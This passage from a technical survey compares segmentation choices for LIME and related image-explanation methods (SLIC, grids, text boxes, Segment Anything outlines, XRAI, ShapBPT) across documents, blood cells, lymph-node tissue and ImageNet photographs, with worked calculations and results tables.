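Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a planted shortcut when the user doesn't know what to look for. They found feature attributions and two other kinds of explanation ineffective in that situation, especially for hard-to-see shortcuts such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a shortcut when it did not. Better superpixel boundaries would do little to help a user who doesn't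 recognise a blur as evidence even when the explanation marks it.

Relations between parts are also hard to localise. A classifier might use the distance between two eyes, or the difference in brightness between a lamp and the wall behind it. Hiding either part destroys the comparison, so both parts receive weight. A low R² may indicate that the parts interact, but not which property the classifier compares.

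SLIC may not draw a border around a low-contrast lesion in a medical scan, even though the lesion has a definite location. For example, suppose superpixel centres are 32 pixels apart and compactness is 10. A pixel at the edge of the lesion is 12 pixels from a centre in healthy tissue and 24 pixels from a centre in the lesion. Its colour matches the lesion and differs from the healthy tissue by only 3.

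- Distance to the healthy centre: √(3² + (12/32)² × 10²) = 4.8
- Distance to the lesion centre: √(0² + (24/32)² × 10²) = 7.5

The pixel joins the healthy superpixel, and would join the lesion only if the colour difference exceeded 6.5. Lowering the compactness to 1 reverses the result, but it also makes the borders follow noise in the scan. A lesion much smaller than the grid spacing may not have a superpixel centre. Zhou and colleagues expected LIME's segmentation to miss faint alterations for a similar reason, but LIME's results didn't consistently improve as they made the alterations more visible.

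### Superpixels on scanned documents

Documents are difficult for superpixels because the evidence is often small print on a large, uniform background. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* compares segmentations on pages from RVL-CDIP. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on the 320,000 training pages, which belong to 16 categories. They then explained its predictions for test pages from three similar-looking categories that it often confused: invoices, budgets and forms.

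Besides quickshift and SLIC, they tried boxes around pieces of text, which they obtained with text-recognition software. With text boxes alone, blank paper is not part of any region. They also tried a plain four-by-four grid, and combinations in which a grid divides the page outside the text boxes. In the coarsest combination, everything outside the boxes is a single region.

All the LIME runs replaced masked superpixels with black, used LIME's usual random masks, and fitted the regression without a ridge penalty. The number of masks ranged from 100 to 8,000. Consistency is the average rank correlation between repeated runs. The last column is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

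| Segmentation | Consistency | R² | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.285 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.733 |
| 4 × 4 grid, no text boxes | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.463 |
| Text boxes, rest as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 | −0.180 |
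| Text boxes + 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.389 |
| Text boxes + 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 | 0.305 |
| Text boxes + 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes + 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.176 |

Text boxes had the best insertion and deletion scores by a wide margin, although the results varied a lot. The insertion score was 0.764 ± 0.303 for text boxes and 0.374 ± 0.244 for SLIC. The researchers conclude that regions should match the structure of the document.

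The plain grid complicates that conclusion. Its 16 rectangles are placed without regard to the text, yet it beats SLIC on every measure except deletion and has the highest consistency of any segmentation. The number of regions explains much of this. Consistency falls steadily as the grid around the text boxes becomes finer, even though the boxes stay the same. The researchers also report that segmentations with more regions need more masks to give stable scores.

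An explanation with stable scores can still locate a feature imprecisely. Each rectangle in the 4 × 4 grid covers 6.25% of the page. If an identification code covered 0.25% of the page, it would fill only 4% of the rectangle containing it, so the localisation precision would be 4%.

The paper's discussion criticises the grid for combining evidence with background, but it gives the grid's deletion score as 0.389, while the paper's table gives 0.126. The discussion also swaps the deletion scores of quickshift and SLIC. In the table, the grid's deletion score is only moderately worse than SLIC's, which only weakly supports the criticism.

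Treating the rest of the page as one region lowers the insertion score from 0.764 in the "text boxes only" version to 0.179, and raises the deletion score from 0.031 to 0.359. The text boxes are the same in both versions, so the fit between borders and text can't explain the change. Black paper may disrupt the classifier, or the size of the region may distort the test. If the curves count pixels, and a background region covering 70% of the page ranks first, hiding it could take the output from 1 to 0 in a single step, with an area under the curve of 0.35. In either case, the treatment of blank paper can change the results as much as the borders do.

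### Did merging hide the identification code?

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) explains that the codes stamped on RVL-CDIP pages indexed them for lawsuits against tobacco companies. Pages with nearby numbers tend to belong to the same category, perhaps because they came from the same files. In the "handwritten" category, about 99.9% of the codes begin with a 5.

Larson and Leach found codes on 92% of 11,200 sampled pages. A classifier given only features of the codes, such as their position and digits, identified the category with 69.2% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. They also trained a ResNet-50 on the full pages. Its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 87.7% when they erased the codes from the test pages with white pixels.

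Erasing the codes doesn't itself seem to have made the pages harder to classify. Four image classifiers that had never trained on RVL-CDIP became slightly more accurate on the altered pages, and a ResNet-50 that trained and tested without codes reached 90.2%. The networks therefore do use the shortcut, but it decides their answer on only a minority of pages. The image networks that Larson and Leach trained lost 11.6 to 18.3 percentage points of accuracy on pages with an unclear or uncorrectable label, and 2.2 to 3.6 points on the others.

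In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, explanations using text boxes ranked the code first on 15 of 60 pages, but those using SLIC ranked it in the top five on only 5 of those 15. On the other 10, its average rank under SLIC was about 39, and its worst was 71. If SLIC produced about 77 regions per page, a region with no measurable effect would be expected to have an average rank of 39.

The researchers argue that SLIC's superpixels are so coarse that they absorb the small code into the surrounding paper, which dilutes the code's importance. This doesn't follow from how LIME calculates scores, because a region's score is the change in the output when the region appears or disappears, not an average over its pixels. In Garreau and Mardaoui's result, a superpixel that contains the whole shape gets the full score of 1, however much background it also contains. A superpixel with the code and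 some irrelevant paper should therefore rank about as high as a box around the code. Merging would make the location less precise, but it would lower the rank only if something else in the superpixel counted against the class.

Splitting the code across superpixels is a better candidate explanation for the low rank. If the network needs the whole code and SLIC spreads it over four superpixels, each gets an eighth of the full score. The paper shows one page on which SLIC did divide the code among several regions, although LIME still marked them. Elsewhere the researchers blame superpixels for breaking text into fragments. But if SLIC split the code in two, each half would get about half the score, which is unlikely to push a leading region down to 39th place.

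The black fill may also be responsible. With SLIC, about half the page turns black in a typical test image, including much of the blank paper. If the network's output then stays near zero whichever regions are visible, the code can't get a high score. With text boxes only, LIME leaves the blank paper visible, so the test images may look more like ordinary documents.

Sampling noise could add to either problem, since SLIC's R² of 0.218 means the scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the output. Noise seems less likely to be the only cause, because SLIC's rankings had an average correlation of 0.792 between runs. If the code analysis used similar settings, a region that belonged in first place would rarely fall to 39th by chance.

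The study changes the borders, the number of regions and the treatment of blank paper all at once, so it can't separate these causes. Changing one thing at a time on the same 15 pages would do so:

| Change | Cause it tests |
|---|---|
| Enlarge the text box around the code to the size of a superpixel | Merging with paper |
| Cut the text box around the code into two or four pieces | Splitting |
| Keep the SLIC regions but use white fill | Black fill |
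| Keep the SLIC regions and black fill, and combine the masks from many runs | Sampling noise |

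## Choosing a segmentation: what the comparisons found

Researchers have compared segmentations on blood cells, photographs, radar images, lymph-node tissue and scanned documents. Their results often conflict, partly because the studies measured different things and partly because changing the algorithm usually also changed the number of regions.

### Malaria cells and hand-marked areas

In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 network to detect malaria in images of blood cells. It classified 96.4% of the test images correctly. They then chose 100 images of infected cells, each with a single visible sign of the parasite, and marked that sign by hand. The network classified 85 of these cells as infected. For those 85, they used the Jaccard index to compare the marked area with LIME's top-scoring superpixel.

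| Segmentation | Mean Jaccard index | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's defaults | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Compact watershed matched the hand-marked areas best and default quickshift worst. However, Schallner and colleagues tuned every method except default quickshift to maximise the index that measures this match, and they mention no separate test images. Tuning quickshift raised its index by 0.37, while switching from tuned quickshift to compact watershed added only 0.09. The study is therefore stronger evidence against LIME's default settings than against quickshift itself.

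Indices of 0.96 and 0.98 are surprisingly high for such small targets. If the sign were a disc 20 pixels across, a superpixel extending one pixel beyond it on all sides would have an index of only 0.83. The calculation may have counted background outside both the sign and the superpixel as agreement, which would raise the figures.

The index also measures how well the marked superpixels agree with people's judgment, not how much they affect the classifier. Schallner and colleagues did not hide the marked superpixels to see whether the network's classification changed.

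They cautioned that compact watershed might do worse when the evidence is large and uneven, because it divides the image into small regions of similar size. They had planned a second test on tobacco plants, but only 81 of the 700 images showed stressed plants. The network reached 50% accuracy on the test images, so they dropped the experiment.

### More than 300 combinations on ImageNet

Pihlgren and Främling varied the regions as well as the scoring formulas in their tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They combined three ways of dividing and hiding the image with 34 pairings of mask sampling and scoring formula, and ran them all on three networks, for a total of 306 combinations. This took close to a billion classifier queries. They also ran a limited check on all 50,000 validation images and found no statistically significant difference from the smaller sample.

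The table gives LIME's symmetric relevance gain, in percentage points, for the 7 by 7 grid and for about 49 SLIC superpixels, averaged over the networks and sampling methods. Higher values are better.

| Regions and smoothing | One score per region | One score per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, bilinear smoothing | 14.9 | 16.5 |
| Grid, Gaussian smoothing | 15.0 | 16.8 |
| SLIC, Gaussian smoothing | 17.4 | 18.2 |

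With the same smoothing and one score per region, SLIC raised LIME's result by 2.4 points and those of PDA, KernelSHAP and RISE by 2.2 to 2.9 points. On SLIC regions, the four formulas differed from one another by at most 0.9 points, so the choice of regions mattered more than the choice of formula.

### How soft-edged masks produce pixel scores

Pihlgren and Främling's pixel scores depend on soft-edged masks, which hide the middle of a region more strongly than its edge. They first drew each mask as a picture, with zeros in the hidden regions and ones elsewhere. A Gaussian filter then replaced each value with a weighted average of the values around it, giving nearby pixels the most weight. If M is the smoothed value at a pixel, the test image has the value

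M × original colour + (1 − M) × fill colour

RISE gets soft edges by enlarging a small grid of zeros and ones to the size of the image and interpolating between the values. This is the bilinear smoothing in the table, and it works only for grids. A Gaussian filter works for regions of any shape, so Pihlgren and Främling could use soft edges with SLIC too.

Their filter had a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and the squares in a 7 by 7 grid on a 224 by 224 image are 32 pixels wide. If a mask hides a single square, the fill makes up about 79% of the colour at the square's centre, 44% at the middle of a side and 25% at a corner. The fill also affects pixels just outside the square.

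The same percentages turn region scores into pixel scores. Let H_s(p) be how strongly pixel p is covered when the mask hides only region s, and let w_s be that region's score. The pixel's score is

w_p = Σ_s w_s H_s(p) / Σ_s H_s(p)

If one square scores 0.60 and all its neighbours score zero, the pixel at its centre gets about 0.48, one at the middle of a side gets 0.27 and one at a corner gets 0.15.

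Gaussian-smoothed pixel scores raised LIME's result by 1.8 points on the grid but by only 0.8 on SLIC regions. One likely reason is that grid lines cut through objects, and smoothing spreads a square's score to the parts of the object in neighbouring squares. SLIC's borders already avoid some of those cuts. Averaging neighbouring scores also reduces sampling noise, which would help both segmentations.

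Every combination in the experiment used soft masks, so it did not test LIME's usual hard-edged superpixels.

### What the averages leave open

The 17.4 for SLIC is an average over eight ways of drawing masks, only three of which used random masks like LIME's. The other five showed or hid one region at a time, or began with masks that showed or hid very few regions. The table combines all eight, so SLIC's advantage in a normal LIME run could be larger or smaller than 2.4 points.

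The number of masks had a much larger effect. Going from 50 to 400 random masks raised LIME's gain by 17.3 points, but a further increase of at least tenfold added only 1.7. With a few hundred masks, switching from a grid to SLIC may help more than adding thousands of queries, if SLIC's average advantage also holds for random masks.

All three networks are convolutional designs from 2012 to 2015. The vision transformers that Jain and colleagues tested kept their predictions much better when parts of an image were missing, so the benefit of SLIC may differ for them. The experiment also used only one target number of regions, 49, so we can't tell from it whether SLIC would still perform better with 16 or 200.

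### The same number of regions in different shapes

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, also kept the number of regions equal, but they tested gradient maps instead of LIME. They averaged the gradient within each group of pixels and gave every pixel in the group that average. On 200 ImageNet photographs, they compared superpixels with squares and with random groups of pixels. These are their results for the plain gradient:

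| Grouping | Deletion, lower is better | Insertion, higher is better |
|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | 14.0% | 54.2% |
| Superpixels | 13.8% | 62.9% |
| Squares | 21.4% | 58.0% |
| Random groups | 23.0% | 42.9% |

Superpixels also beat squares on both tests with three other gradient methods. This supports Pihlgren and Främling's result for photographs, because the number of groups can't explain the difference. The choice among quickshift, SLIC, Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher and compact watershed seemed to matter little, although Gong and colleagues judged this by looking at example maps.

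They recommend 1,000 to 2,000 groups for their ImageNet experiment, but that advice doesn't apply to LIME. A gradient map takes the same number of network calculations however many groups it has, whereas LIME with 1,000 regions has 1,001 unknowns and needs more than 1,001 masks.

Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, varied both the size and shape of the regions they hid, using squares 8, 32 or 128 pixels wide and SLIC superpixels of matching size. Their network marks flooded areas in radar images of 512 by 512 pixels. They hid one region at a time and recorded how much the probability of water fell in the rest of the predicted flood.

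Squares and superpixels of similar size had scores in the same range, but smaller regions had lower scores. This is expected because a 128-pixel square covers 1/16 of the image, while an 8-pixel square covers 1/4,096. A score of 0.05 can therefore be high in a fine segmentation and low in a coarse one.

Shape still mattered in some places. A large square over a narrow river also covered the banks, so the square's score combined the effects of both, whereas a superpixel that followed the river could separate them. Schlegel and Hänsch judged this by looking at the maps. Their deletion test included only squares 32 pixels wide, so it did not establish whether squares or superpixels were more faithful.

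### Lymph-node images

Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva (2019) compared SLIC, quickshift and Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher on 96-by-96-pixel microscope images in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Classification of Lymph Node Metastases*. They explained two networks that detect tumour tissue, using black fill and 10,000 masks per image. Quickshift gives the least control over the number of superpixels, so they ran it first and adjusted the other two algorithms to produce the same number.

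Researchers comparing three segmentation algorithms examined about 40 images by eye and usually settled on 20 to 40 superpixels per image. With hundreds of superpixels, nearly all the scores were close to zero. The three algorithms roughly agreed on the most important areas, but SLIC tended to produce the lowest scores. In some images with uniform tissue, Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher merged most of the tumour into one large superpixel, which often scored above 0.95.

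Such a high score doesn't mean the segmentation is better. Hiding a superpixel that covers most of the image removes almost everything the network could use, whereas SLIC splits the same evidence among many superpixels.

Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues also proposed a method with no segmentation settings to tune. They ran LIME on seven grids, with 9 to 576 squares, and added up the seven maps. The combined map was less detailed than the average map from the three superpixel algorithms but mostly agreed with it. At 10,000 masks per grid, the method would need 70,000 queries. The finest grid, with squares 4 pixels wide, contributed almost nothing.

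The grids may have had an advantage on these images. The labels depend only on whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain tumour tissue, and the middle square of the 3 by 3 grid covers exactly that area.

### Evolving a segmentation

The settings for Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher took a long time to choose by hand. Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva (2020), in *Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases*, therefore used a genetic algorithm, which varies and combines the best settings found so far over many generations. Their method, EvEx, adjusts the scale, the initial blur and the minimum segment size. It runs LIME with 200 masks for each combination of settings and has three goals:

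- a high R²
- a high score for the top region
- a small area for that region.

The third goal discourages the search from choosing one giant superpixel. Because the goals conflict, EvEx keeps the Pareto front, which is every combination that no other combination beats on one goal without doing worse on another. The front contained 37 combinations on average, and EvEx averages their maps to make the final explanation.

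The EvEx evaluation used eight images, with four random seeds for each. In seven images, the highest-scoring area lay inside the outline that medical experts had drawn around the tumour, and in the eighth it lay mostly inside. Where the average score was above 0.5, the standard deviation between seeds was at most about 30% of that average.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues chose images that the network had classified correctly and in which the tumour filled only part of the picture. Neither lymph-node study hid the marked areas to test whether the prediction depended on them.

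The search can also favour segmentations that fit noise, because 200 masks are few for a fine segmentation. With 150 regions and no ridge penalty, even random outputs would give an R² of about 0.75. The search also aims for a high top score, which may counteract this tendency.

Each full search took six to eight hours. With 80 combinations per generation, 200 generations and 200 masks per combination, testing every combination separately would take 3.2 million queries. Averaging the maps from a few different segmentations takes less computation. If an area scores highly in all of them, its score is less likely to depend on the position of a single border.

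### Why SLIC wins on photographs and loses on documents

On ImageNet photographs, SLIC beat a grid with about the same number of regions. On the scanned pages in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, a 4 by 4 grid beat SLIC on most measures. But that grid had only 16 regions, while SLIC had at least 71, since one identification code ranked 71st among them. The result shows that a coarse grid can beat finer superpixels, but not that squares are better than superpixels of the same size.

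How well a segmentation works also depends on the images. SLIC can follow the edge of a dog or a car, but a printed page has few edges of that size.

The two medical comparisons also seem to conflict on SLIC, which closely matched the hand-marked malaria parasites but had the lowest scores on lymph-node tissue. A parasite is a small, compact spot that can fit into one superpixel, whereas tumour tissue can fill much of the image. The comparisons also used different measures. The Jaccard index penalises a region that is too large, while a high LIME score can simply mean that the region covers a lot of evidence.

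### Choosing the number of regions

The number of regions has to suit both the size of the evidence and the number of masks available. Suppose the evidence covers 8% of a 224 by 224 image and contributes 0.40 to the output, spread evenly over its area. If the surrogate's typical error on one image is 0.2, a standard error equal to one-tenth of each piece's score would require roughly these numbers of masks:

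| Regions | Average width of a region | Score of each piece | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 45 pixels | 0.20 | 430 |
| 50 | 32 pixels | 0.10 | 1,650 |
| 100 | 22 pixels | 0.05 | 6,500 |
| 200 | 16 pixels | 0.025 | 25,800 |

Doubling the number of regions halves their scores, which roughly quadruples the number of masks needed. If the regions interact, their scores can fall faster. For LIME's default of 1,000 masks, about 50 regions is a reasonable start for a photograph of this size. With only a few hundred masks, 25 is safer. Small images may need fewer regions, as the lymph-node images did.

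A user looking for a mark 20 pixels wide needs about 100 regions to locate it with any precision, and therefore several thousand masks. If that takes too much computation, the user can hide the suspected mark by hand and compare the effect with that of hiding similar-sized patches elsewhere.

A second segmentation with two to four times as many regions is worth running. If a large region scores highly but all its parts score near zero, the evidence may be redundant, the parts may work only together, or the second run may have too few masks. A report should give the number of regions the program returned, not the number requested.

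### Setting the compactness

None of these comparisons isolated the effect of compactness on how faithful the explanations were. Pihlgren and Främling used scikit-image's default SLIC settings, which include a compactness of 10, so their results support that value as a starting point for photographs but don't show that it is the best one.

SLIC's distance formula gives a rule for setting the compactness, m. Suppose the colours on either side of an edge are uniform and differ by c CIELAB units. If m is below c, any pixel within one grid interval of a centre on its own side will join that side, even if a centre across the edge is much closer. A faint lesion that differs from healthy tissue by 3 units therefore needs a compactness below 3. The rule assumes SLIC's original scaling of colour and distance, which some software changes.

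Noise sets the lower limit on compactness. If neighbouring pixels in plain tissue differ by 4 units because of grain in the scan, a compactness below 3 will make the borders follow the grain. Blurring the image for segmentation can reduce the noise but can also weaken the lesion's edge.

Before running LIME, the user should draw the superpixel borders over the image. The value of m should be lower if the borders cross a clear edge that might matter, and higher if they are ragged in plain areas.

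### When to use a grid

A grid is the better choice for comparing the same positions across many images, such as scans with the same alignment. It also suits images where SLIC has no useful edges to follow, and cases where a rough location is enough. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues found that replacing superpixels with a grid made LIME more stable.

Grids also work well with vision transformers that can drop tokens. On a 224 by 224 image, a grid square 32 pixels wide covers exactly four of the network's 16-pixel patches, so the program can drop those four tokens without removing any part of the neighbouring regions.

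A grid's main weakness is that its lines are placed arbitrarily. RISE shifts its masks by a random number of pixels so that the same places don't always fall at the centre of a square. LIME needs fixed regions for its regression, but a user can run it on two grids, one shifted by half a square, and average the two maps.

For an unfamiliar kind of image, one can test SLIC and a grid on a few dozen examples, using the same fill, masks and number of regions for both. If SLIC's symmetric relevance gain is no higher than the grid's, the grid is preferable because it has no compactness parameter to tune.

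## Using learned, hierarchical or hand-drawn regions

SLIC groups pixels by colour and position, so it may put a white dog and the snow behind it in one superpixel and cut a black-and-white cow into several. Object outlines drawn by a person or predicted by a neural network can avoid both problems. Hierarchical methods test large regions and the smaller ones inside them, instead of using a single division of the image.

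### Object outlines from Segment Anything

Knab and colleagues replaced LIME's superpixels with outlines from Segment Anything, which can outline both objects and their parts. Their method, DSEG-LIME, keeps LIME's random masks, fill and regression. It forms the regions as follows:

1. Lay a 32 by 32 grid of points over the image and let Segment Anything outline what it finds at each point. The outlines can overlap, since a point on a car door may produce both the door and the whole car.
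2. Discard outlines smaller than 500 pixels.
3. Arrange the remaining outlines in a tree. For each pair A and B, calculate the share of B that lies inside A, |A ∩ B| / |B|. If it exceeds a set threshold, B becomes a part of A.
4. Keep the outlines at the top of the tree, which are not part of anything larger.
5. Assign each pixel outside these outlines to the nearest region.
6. Run LIME. For more detail, split the highest-scoring regions into their parts and run LIME again.

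Suppose the car covers 20,000 pixels and the door 3,000, of which 2,900 lie inside the car's outline. The overlap is about 97% of the door but only 14.5% of the car, so the door counts as part of the car.

Two of these steps can hide evidence. Step 5 may add a strip of road to the car's region, so the car's score includes the road's effect. Step 2 removes any region smaller than about 22 by 22 pixels, so a small watermark or identification code becomes part of whatever surrounds it.

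### What the DSEG-LIME tests found

The preservation and deletion checks that gave the earlier results for SLIC compared five segmentations on EfficientNetB4. Most of the 100 images came from ImageNet, some came from another photo collection, COCO, and an image generator made three. DSEG-LIME produced about 21 regions per image on average, and Knab and colleagues tuned the other algorithms to produce similar numbers. Each explanation used 256 masks and marked at most three regions. These are the results with standard LIME:

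| | DSEG-LIME | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher | Watershed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes when the marked regions are hidden (of 100) | 72 | 39 | 33 | 43 | 44 |
| Answer stays when only the marked regions are shown (of 100) | 77 | 74 | 68 | 71 | 79 |
| Share of the image marked | 17% | 15% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Average rating by people, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 3.01 | 1.99 | 3.25 | 2.59 |
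| Seconds per explanation | 28.5 | 16.1 | 28.6 | 15.9 | 15.7 |

In the deletion check, hiding the regions marked by DSEG-LIME changed the classifier's answer almost twice as often as hiding those marked with SLIC. In the preservation check, DSEG-LIME was only slightly better than SLIC, and watershed was slightly better than both.

The limit of three marked regions probably accounts for part of the gain. With 21 superpixels of similar size, three cover about 14% of the image. If a dog fills 25% of the image, some of it stays visible after the program hides all three, whereas hiding a single outlined region can remove the whole dog.

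The gain also depends on the classifier. DSEG-LIME's lead over SLIC in the deletion check was 33 images for EfficientNetB4, 16 for ResNet-101, 8 for a vision transformer and 3 for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network.

One further test contradicts the other results. Knab and colleagues removed regions in order of score until the answer changed, and measured the area under the output curve. Lower is better, and DSEG-LIME's 1.12 was worse than SLIC's 0.81. When they used the same outlines with S-LIME, GLIME and BayLIME, the value fell to between 0.44 and 0.50, although the deletion check barely changed. The same gap appears for the other three networks, but never with SLIC. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but an error or an unreported difference in the set-up seems more likely than a real weakness of the outlines.

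Of the 87 people who rated the explanations, 59 were paid online participants and 28 came from near the research group. Each compared the explanations for 20 images, and DSEG-LIME came first in 1,042 of the 1,740 comparisons, or 60%.

### Are objects the classifier's units?

An object outline shows how a person divides the picture, which may not match the parts the classifier uses. For example, a network may recognise a zebra by a few stripes. An explanation that marks the whole zebra then looks right and passes the deletion check, because hiding the zebra also hides the stripes.

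Knab and colleagues accept that an explanation people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works. They say they added automatic tests to the ratings for this reason, and that every version of LIME simplifies the classifier anyway. The tests support the claim that the marked objects contain evidence the classifier needs, but can't show which part of the object that evidence is.

The second round of LIME, on the parts of the top regions, is meant to show which parts of those regions mattered. For a picture of a horse–zebra hybrid that the network classified as a zebra, the first round marked the whole animal and the second marked areas with zebra-like patterns. Over the 100 images, however, the second round reduced the deletion result from 72 to 45 and the preservation result from 77 to 63, which removed most of the advantage over SLIC. It also raised the time per explanation to 47.6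 seconds.

Segment Anything can also fail to divide an image. For a picture of a hermit crab on sand of a similar colour, SLIC produced separate regions, but Segment Anything returned the whole image as one region, which leaves LIME nothing to compare.

DSEG-LIME is worth the extra time for photographs with several distinct objects, when the user wants to know which object influenced the classification. SLIC is safer for textures, small marks, camouflaged objects and specialised images such as medical scans, where an object segmentation model may not produce useful regions.

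### Explain Any Concept

Explain Any Concept (Sun et al., 2023) also takes its regions from Segment Anything, but scores them with Shapley values. To avoid running the full classifier on every mask, it trains a simple stand-in that reuses the classifier's last layer, so it needs access to the network's internals.

Knab and colleagues compared Explain Any Concept with DSEG-LIME on 50 images and a ResNet. Hiding the regions marked by Explain Any Concept changed the prediction for 38 images, against 27 for DSEG-LIME. Showing only the marked regions preserved the prediction for 35 images, against 20 for DSEG-LIME. Explain Any Concept marked 11% of the image and DSEG-LIME marked 25%. Since both methods start from the same kind of outline, the scoring and selection steps probably explain much of the difference.

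The method took 327 seconds per image, compared with 8 for DSEG-LIME and 3 for LIME with SLIC. That may be acceptable for a few important images if the network's internals are available.

### Regions drawn by hand

With LIMEcraft, by Hryniewska and colleagues, the user outlines the areas of interest and the program divides the rest of the image into superpixels. A doctor who suspects that a skin-cancer classifier responds to the ruler in some photographs can outline the ruler to get a separate score for it. SLIC may merge the ruler's thin marks with the skin beside them.

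LIMEcraft also lets the user change the colour, shape or position of the selected area and run the classifier again to see which property matters. If moving the ruler changes the output but recolouring it does not, the ruler's colour is unlikely to explain the prediction.

Drawing regions by hand takes time for every image, so it works best with a few images and a specific suspicion to test. For scanned documents, text-recognition software can automatically produce boxes that serve as regions. The main risk of drawing by hand is that people outline only what they expect to matter. They should draw the regions before seeing any scores and include a few areas they believe are irrelevant, for comparison.

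### The patches of a vision transformer

The patches of a vision transformer make convenient regions because a program can drop their tokens instead of choosing a fill.

A vision transformer's patches aren't necessarily the units it uses to recognise things. Its first attention layer combines information from different patches, and a patch border can cut through an eye just as any grid line can.

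An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches, and LIME could need tens of thousands of masks to score them separately. Merging them into two-by-two blocks leaves 49 regions.

*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) reduces the number of masks with a different method, WaFR. It divides an ordinary-sized image into 256 squares and estimates their scores from 1,023 masks. Each square's score is the sum of its own part and parts shared with neighbouring squares, in blocks of up to 16 by 16 squares. A penalty sets most of these parts to zero, so the regression favours either a few important squares or a few larger areas with similar scores.

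On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, WaFR scored 0.069 on deletion, where lower is better, compared with 0.134 for LIME. Their insertion scores were nearly the same, at 0.717 for WaFR and 0.718 for LIME. WaFR used about as many queries as LIME does by default. The penalty helps when the evidence is compact or smooth, but would help less when the evidence is in many small, scattered pieces.

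Blocks of patches are worth trying before SLIC mainly when the transformer accepts missing tokens.

### XRAI

XRAI, by Kapishnikov and colleagues (2019), first calculates the integrated gradient of every pixel. It then runs the Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher segmentation method at several scales, which produces overlapping regions of different sizes. Starting with no pixels marked, it repeatedly adds the region whose unmarked pixels have the highest average attribution.

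Suppose a dog covers 3,000 pixels with a total attribution of 30, and its ear covers 400 of those pixels with a total of 12. The ear averages 0.030 per pixel and the whole dog 0.010, so XRAI adds the ear first. The rest of the dog then averages 18/2,600, or about 0.007, and XRAI ranks it against other regions at that value. If the attribution were spread evenly over the dog, the ear and the whole dog would have the same average, and XRAI could add the whole dog at once.

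Averaging scores over a region's pixels, as XRAI does, keeps large regions from ranking highest merely because of their size. LIME's score for a superpixel is closer to a sum over its pixels, so dividing each score by the superpixel's area gives a ranking more like XRAI's.

Like integrated gradients, XRAI is cheaper than LIME with SLIC but needs access to the network's internals.

### ShapBPT and trees of merged regions

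ShapBPT, which Rashid and colleagues presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, needs only the classifier's outputs. It starts from single pixels and builds a binary partition tree by repeatedly merging the two most similar neighbouring regions until one region covers the image. It then works down from the top of the tree, dividing each region's contribution between the two regions that were merged to form it.

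Let P and Q be the two halves of a region, S the part of the image that is visible elsewhere, and v the classifier's output. The contribution of P is then

½ [v(S ∪ P) − v(S)] + ½ [v(S ∪ P ∪ Q) − v(S ∪ Q)]

This is the average of the effects of revealing P before Q and after Q. The program repeats the calculation inside P, once with Q visible and once with Q hidden. The result is an Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value that averages only over orders in which the regions of each branch appear consecutively.

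The tree can therefore change the scores. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only when regions a, b and c are all visible. Each region has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the tree joins a and b first, only the orders that keep them together count (abc, bac, cab and cba). The last region to appear gets the credit, so c scores 1/2 and a and b score 1/4 each. The classifier treats all three alike, so c scores higher only because of its place in the tree.

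With a hierarchy of regions, the program can concentrate its queries on branches that have large effects on the classifier's output and leave an empty sky as one region. The user doesn't have to choose the number of regions in advance.

Danese and colleagues compared ShapBPT with LIME and with PartitionSHAP, which uses a similar tree but cuts the image into rectangles regardless of its content. They removed and restored pixels in the same small steps for every method.

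| | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.134 | 0.718 | 0.111 | 0.635 |
| ShapBPT | 0.125 | 0.714 | 0.096 | 0.640 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.066 | 0.734 | 0.051 | 0.659 |

On these photographs, ShapBPT did only slightly better than LIME and the plain rectangles beat both, so following the picture's edges gave a tree method no advantage. On crops of tissue slides, ShapBPT separated tumour from the surrounding tissue much better than LIME did. It ranked a random tumour pixel above a random nearby pixel about 74% of the time, compared with about 60% for LIME.

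ShapBPT is a reasonable replacement for SLIC when the size of the image regions supporting a prediction is unknown, as in tissue images, but these results give little reason to switch for ordinary photographs.

### Shapes as regions

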